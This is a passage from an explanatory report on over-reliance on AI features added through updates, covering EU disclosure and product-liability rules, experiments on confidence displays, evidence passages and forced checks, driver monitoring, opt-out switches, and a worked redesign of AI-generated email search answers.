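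Under the guidelines, a line in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant" or a general statement that "services on this website use AI". Companies must also keep people informed throughout the system's life, so the duty should cover a chatbot added to an existing product through an update. It doesn't appear to require a company to announce a new model behind a chatbot that users already know is AI.

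Many quiet additions fall outside the duty to give notice. The guidelines exclude spam filters, recommendation systems, auto-complete, automated transcription and background tools whose output a user can see but not respond to. Epic's sepsis score would probably belong to that last group. Search that only finds existing pages is also not covered. Generated answers seem to be covered, because the guidelines count a single question and reply as an interaction. However, a company need not give notice where the use of AI is obvious.

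Companies also don't have to disclose AI-drafted messages that a person has "properly reviewed" and sent. How regulators interpret "properly" matters a lot, because many doctors in the planted-error experiment sent faulty drafts unedited.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July and left formal adoption until translations were ready.

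Article 50 also requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). These marks may help other software detect AI content, but a person reading a summary on a phone may not see them.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires companies to provide information about accuracy and limits, and to make the people who oversee those systems aware of automation bias. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 (Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026), and to August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products such as lifts and surgical robots (Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*). Even then, much of the information will go to the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, and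 not to the patient. For now, the Act mainly requires companies to disclose that AI is present. Of the kinds of notice, this one has the least evidence that it helps people decide when to check the AI's output.

An older EU law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019, deals more directly with change. A company that alters a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised must have a valid reason under the contract and tell the customer clearly. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for the customer, the company must give notice in advance, and the customer can usually leave. These rules cover functions added later, but a company that adds an AI feature will naturally describe it as an improvement, which needs no advance notice.

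### Liability when a new function causes harm

A notice doesn't compensate anyone who gets hurt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the company was careless.

The directive also limits how far a company can protect itself with warnings. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. According to the directive's preamble, this includes foreseeable lapses of concentration, and a company can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. A carmaker that tells drivers to pay attention could therefore still be liable if the car's design made inattention predictable.

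The 1985 directive let a company defend itself by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product. The new directive, which replaces it, removes that defence when the defect comes from an update under the company's control or from the company's failure to supply an update needed for safety.

However, the new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A car sold in 2024 that gains a function in 2027 will generally stay under the old rules unless the update amounts to a "substantial modification", which the preamble treats as putting a new product on the market. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, this means roughly a change in performance or purpose that the original risk assessment didn't foresee and that creates or increases a danger. Courts will have to decide whether a new lane-changing function qualifies. Many of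 the products now receiving AI features were sold before the deadline, so for years the new rules will protect their owners only if an update counts as a substantial modification.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. Someone who misses a tax deadline because of a bad summary would have to claim under other laws. A wrong medical answer from a search engine is a harder case. According to the preamble, information is not a product, and in 2021 the Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A court may one day have to decide whether software that generates the same tip is more like the newspaper or a faulty machine.

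## Interface designs that help users rely on the right things

Most people read a notice once, if at all, but they see a product's interface every time they use it, so a designer can help them at the moment they decide whether to check something. The right design depends on the problem. Someone who doesn't know that a machine wrote a sentence needs a sign that it did, while someone who knows but has stopped checking needs an easier way to check, or a push to do so. Nearly every design takes some of the user's time or attention, even when the AI's output was correct.

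### Showing when the function is acting

If users don't notice a new AI feature, designers can make its output look different from everything around it. A search page could put generated text in a shaded box, and a medical record could show drafted sentences in another colour until a doctor approves them.

The Airbus A320's display suggests that such a sign should be part of what people already read. Later versions changed the number pilots read, showing the fast descent as "-3300" instead of "-33". Apple's italics for notification summaries likewise change the text itself, whereas a small symbol beside the text is easier to miss. This is an inference from a few cases, though, and a person can notice the italics and still believe the summary.

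A mode display also fails if people can't read it. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, found this problem when recruiting car owners for a survey. People first had to say that they had partial automation and used it at least sometimes. They then saw a dashboard from their make of car and had to find the set speed, the sign that the system had detected a vehicle ahead, and the sign that it was helping to steer. The researchers turned away 1,491 people who couldn't, and the same number met all the conditions for the survey. The researchers set the task to catch people who exaggerated their experience to get into the survey, and some of those who failed probably had. But even if half of them had, about a third of the genuine users also failed.

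### Showing doubt

A confidence display gives an estimate of how likely each AI answer is to be correct, so that users can check the doubtful ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared three such displays with no display. The 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. One display gave a single score for the whole answer, another scored each step of the reasoning, and the third shaded doubtful words in red.

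None of the displays made people more accurate. People were right 62% to 65% of the time with a display and 66% without one. The red shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. With the step-by-step scores, people clicked a link for 32% of the answers instead of 56%, and they searched the web less. Seeing the scores may have made some people feel that the answers had already been checked.

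A display like this can only be as good as the scores behind it, and the researchers note that language models are often confident when they are wrong. Suppose an assistant gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and flags 20 as doubtful, including 4 of the wrong ones. Someone who checks the flagged answers finds 4 errors, twice as many as 20 random checks would find on average. But someone who used to check 50 answers at random and now checks only the flagged ones does 30 fewer checks and finds 4 errors instead of about 5.

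Other results on showing uncertainty are mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites two laboratory studies in which signs of uncertainty reduced over-reliance or helped people catch errors. In a third it cites, marking uncertain words reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down and didn't reliably improve their reliance overall. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 studies, lists uncertainty displays as having no effect, but cites only one study for this.

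Evidence may help more than a score, because people can check the answer against it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that an ordinary search method had picked as most relevant. A third read an AI-written explanation of the answer.

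The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy (86%, 83% and 81%), but they did differ in the kinds of mistakes they made. The table shows what their average accuracy and acceptance rates imply for 100 answers, 30 of them wrong.

| What people could consult | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | Right answers rejected, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 8 | 6 |
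| Three paragraphs | 33 | 6 | 11 |
| AI explanation | 25 | 18 | 1 |

People who read the AI explanation were the fastest, but they accepted about 60% of the wrong answers. They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did, although they trusted the explanations no more than those groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

The test put AI explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check it. An explanation that gave the case for and against might mislead people less. The three paragraphs had a drawback too, since people rejected more right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain the evidence. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than people with the AI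 explanation.

For most short answers, showing the passage that should support the answer looks like the best compromise. A bare link is worse because few people open it, and earlier experiments found that links raise trust even when they are broken or irrelevant.

### Forcing a check

Because evidence doesn't help people who have stopped looking at it, some designers use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think, or at least pause, before they can accept advice. Most later work on forcing functions in AI starts from an experiment that Buçinca and colleagues reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had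 to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or make their own choice first.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who faced a forced check. Forced checks also raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI chose correctly on 49% of the same questions, so the checks restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. On the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the drop wasn't significant.

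Forced checks made no significant difference to accuracy across all the questions. They helped when the AI was wrong, so people probably also made slightly less use of its correct suggestions.

A forced check can quickly take up too much time. The 30-second wait adds 50 minutes over 100 questions. If 25 of the AI's suggestions are wrong and the wait reduces the share of those that users follow from 64% to 48%, it prevents 4 mistakes, with 12.5 minutes of waiting for each. If only two suggestions were wrong and the wait worked equally well, preventing each mistake would take more than two and a half hours. Requiring a click takes almost no time, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs.

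This experiment only partly supports the idea that users dislike the designs that help them. Participants rated the forced checks as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the small drops in trust and willingness to use the system weren't significant. The clearer result is a correlation between liking and trusting the system more and doing worse when it was wrong. People may have liked being spared the effort, or they may not have noticed the mistakes and so had less to dislike.

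Later experiments give less support for forced checks. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* rates them as helpful, but again cites a single study, and 20 of the 22 studies it reviews used lay people or online workers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three kinds of forced check failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking things through, who may need the help most.

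*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested forced checks on tasks closer to office work. 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the AI's plan, another had to say what would happen if a step failed or changed, and a third did both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

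People who looked for assumptions over-relied less than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely than the control group to judge the drafts correctly. Participants found the combination of both questions the most helpful, although it didn't significantly reduce over-reliance either. None of the 12 people in separate interviews thought that the plain button supported critical thinking. People evidently don't always prefer the checks that help them.

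A badly designed check makes people spend effort on the interface instead of the content. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people six versions of a chatbot with deliberate obstacles. In one, users had to write a tentative answer before the chatbot replied. In another, the reply stayed blurred unless they held down four keys at once, which kept both hands busy. All six versions increased people's workload and slowed them down, but made the finished text feel more like their own. Effects on memory varied. The study didn't measure whether people caught errors, so it is better evidence of the drawbacks than of the benefits.

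These results support using forced checks sparingly, where a mistake would be serious and the check makes the user look at the evidence. A program might reasonably make someone open the original invoice before paying an amount that an AI has extracted from it. Making users wait before every summary would mostly waste their time.

### Keeping drivers involved

A driver using partial automation has to check continuously, so a question before each use wouldn't be enough. Carmakers mainly monitor the driver instead. Cameras that track a driver's eyes are better than steering wheel sensors, which a driver can trigger with a small nudge while looking at a phone.

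The crashes with Ford's BlueCruise showed that cameras have weaknesses too. A system could stop brief glances from resetting its timer by adding up how long the driver has watched the road over the past several seconds. A phone held in the driver's line of sight is harder to detect, because gaze direction doesn't show what the driver is attending to.

IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* combines monitoring with other requirements. For example, drivers must start or confirm each lane change, and adaptive cruise control must not set off again by itself after a long stop or while the driver is looking away. The system also must not work when automatic emergency braking is off. These rules leave small decisions to the driver and prevent some of the worst combinations of settings, though a driver can still confirm a lane change without looking properly.

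Subaru's DriverFocus, a camera system that can monitor drivers even when no automation is on, offers some reassurance to any carmakers who worry that customers will hate being watched. Dealerfloor (2026) reports that 87% of nearly 3,500 owners in an IIHS survey kept it on all or most of the time, and 64% believed it made them safer drivers. But *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* points out that drivers who get many alerts would probably benefit most. Many of them could be among the minority who often switch the system off.

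Another approach is to let drivers steer together with the car. Lane centering holds a car in the middle of its lane. In some cars it switches off when the driver moves slightly within the lane, while in others it stays on and adapts. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports on a survey of 1,260 owners. Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed shared steering, while Tesla's and General Motors' systems stopped centering the car when the driver steered.

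Owners of cars with and without shared steering watched videos of motorway driving and said what they would do. On an empty road, both groups were about equally likely to say they would put their hands on the wheel. When passing a pickup and trailer at the edge of the next lane, owners of cars with shared steering were 40% less likely than the other group to say they would keep their hands off, and 48% less likely when the trailer had been weaving.

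This suggests that shared steering encourages drivers to get involved when the road looks dangerous, but the survey didn't measure their attention or driving. Buyers of the four makes also differ. Each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that didn't, so that difference is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Most owners in every group thought their car shared the steering, including owners of cars that didn't. IIHS therefore suggests that experience may matter more than understanding, since people who have repeatedly had to switch a system back on may become reluctant to touch the wheel. The survey gives little support to the argument that switching the system off when the driver steers avoids confusion over who is steering, because most Tesla and General Motors owners misunderstood what their car did. Shared steering might also prevent some crashes like the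 111 in NHTSA's Autopilot inquiry in which drivers had cancelled the steering by accident.

### Introducing a change

Microsoft's Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction, which Amershi and colleagues published in 2019, contain 18 rules for designers. Two of them apply directly to updates. Designers should limit disruptive changes and tell users when the AI system gains or changes a capability. In the researchers' main test, 49 designers looked for examples of the rules in 20 popular products. This test shows that designers could understand and apply the guidelines, but it does not show that following them reduces over-reliance.

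The rule on limiting disruption is the more valuable of the two if an update adds errors where users have learned to trust the product. Holding back such an update protects everyone, while a notice helps only those who read it and can act on it. But holding it back also deprives some users of the new version's improvements elsewhere. A company could reduce that loss by keeping the old model for the affected questions and using the new one for the rest.

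A company can look for such errors by releasing an update to a small share of users first. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that it isn't enough to ask whether those users like the new version. The company also has to check specific kinds of questions separately. Suppose 1% of the questions people ask a chatbot are about drug doses, and an update adds errors to 3% of those answers. If the company checks 500 random answers from the trial, it will probably find none of these errors, because the expected number is 0.15. If it checks 500 answers about doses, it will find about 15.

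When the update reaches everyone, an explanation is most useful the first time someone uses the changed function, and it should focus on what has changed. Kim's simulator research supports this focus, since drivers had the most trouble where a new system was inconsistent with a familiar one. For example, an email program could display "this answer may combine details from different messages", which users wouldn't have learned from years of searching their inboxes.

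Users might remember a failure better after practising on it than after having it explained. In Beggiato and Krems's study, people forgot problems they had read about but never encountered, so a rare failure may need a demonstration. An AI coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support for this, since participants fixed more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions had performed, though practice may partly explain the improvement. A demonstration takes up every user's time, and someone who has practised on one failure may watch only for that one.

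### Opt-in, opt-out and a single off switch

The dispute over an Instagram image-generation tool that Meta paused in 2026 was partly about whether people should have to opt out of AI features, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Opt in or opt out?* (2026). Whether a feature is on by default affects how people rely on it as well as whether they have consented to it.

Requiring users to opt in to an AI feature gives everyone who uses it a chance to learn that it exists. This helps people notice the feature better than any label does. But some people who would benefit will never find the setting, which matters most for safety features. Opting in also doesn't make people's trust accurate, and those who choose an AI feature may be the people who already trust AI the most.

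A feature that is on by default with an opt-out reaches more people than an opt-in feature, including many who never learn that they have a choice. This approach works best for features that do little harm when they fail and that people would want if they knew about them. A company can weaken an opt-out by making people repeat it, as Google does with the "Web" filter that users must apply after each search.

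A single switch that turns off all AI features saves people from searching menus for each new one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built one after its plans for AI caused a backlash. Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), says in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that in the months after the launch, about 1% of Firefox users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off specific features. Users were more likely to turn off features closer to generative AI than features such as translation. He doesn't explain how Mozilla counted users.

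These figures don't show that the other users consented. To use the controls, a person has to know that the browser contains AI, dislike some of it, know that the controls exist and bother to find them. Suppose 40% of users wanted at least one feature off, a fifth of those knew about the controls, and half of those who knew used them. Then 4% would use the controls, the same share as if only 4% of users objected and all of them acted. People who objected strongly may have left for another browser, and many others may never have come across the features. Enzor-DeMeo himself warns against reading the figures as a sign that people love AI.

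Whether people leave AI features on or off reveals little about how well calibrated their trust is. Someone who leaves a summary tool on may ignore it, check it carefully or believe every word. Someone who turns everything off may be missing a translation tool that would have helped them. A single switch invites people to make one judgement about functions with very different error rates. Controls for each feature, which Firefox also offers, let people be more specific, but only if they know how the features differ.

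People also need to know what a switch covers. Enzor-DeMeo notes that "AI" has no agreed definition and can include the machine learning behind translation. In October 2026 Microsoft was testing a switch in its Edge browser for AI that runs on the user's own computer. Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI*, points out that it wasn't clear exactly what the switch turned off. Someone who flips it may wrongly assume that nothing left in the browser uses AI.

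### Redesigning an update to email search

Suppose an email program has always answered a search with a list of messages, and its maker now plans to add a generated answer above the list. Someone who searches "when is the rent due" will read "The rent is due on the 5th", even though a later message from the landlord changed the date to the 1st. The old search would have shown both messages. In the maker's original plan, the generated answer appears for everyone overnight, in the same typeface as the message list, with a link to one message.

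The table gives a safer version. "Tested" means an experiment on a similar task supports the step, and "inference" means the step follows from the evidence but still needs its own test.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Release to a few volunteers, and check answers about money, travel and deadlines against the messages | Errors where people already trust the search | Inference |
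| Offer the answer when someone first types a question, and keep the message list if they decline | Not knowing that the function exists | Inference |
| Put the answer in its own box, in a different typeface | Mistaking it for the text of a message | Inference |
| Show the relevant sentences from the messages, with their dates | Checking takes too long | Tested |
| Leave out the percentage score | False reassurance | Partly tested |
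| Let the user try a sample inbox in which the answer misses a changed date | Not knowing how it fails | Partly tested |
| Require the user to open the message before copying an amount or account number | Accepting an expensive mistake | Partly tested |
| Put an off switch for this function inside the box | Unwanted use | Inference |

Showing sentences from the messages is the best-supported step, because Irons and colleagues found that people given relevant passages caught errors well and worked faster than people given the full article. But an inbox differs from a news article because the program has to find the landlord's later message. If it shows only the sentence that agrees with its answer, the evidence will also mislead the user. It should look for the most recent messages on the subject, whether or not they support the answer.

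Requiring users to open the message is a forced check, so the program should do it only when the stakes justify it. If opening the message takes 20 seconds and 4% of answers are wrong, the earlier rule makes the check worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than about eight minutes. Paying the wrong account would easily waste that much time, but going to the wrong entrance of a gym wouldn't, so the program should give the gym answer without requiring the check.

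The maker could test the whole design by giving volunteers an inbox in which the researchers already know which dates and amounts have changed. One group would use the original design and the other the redesign. The researchers would count the wrong answers people accepted and the right ones they rejected, and measure how long they took. The steps in the design could also interfere with each other. For example, people who get used to seeing a supporting sentence beside every answer may start to treat the sentence as proof and stop reading its date.
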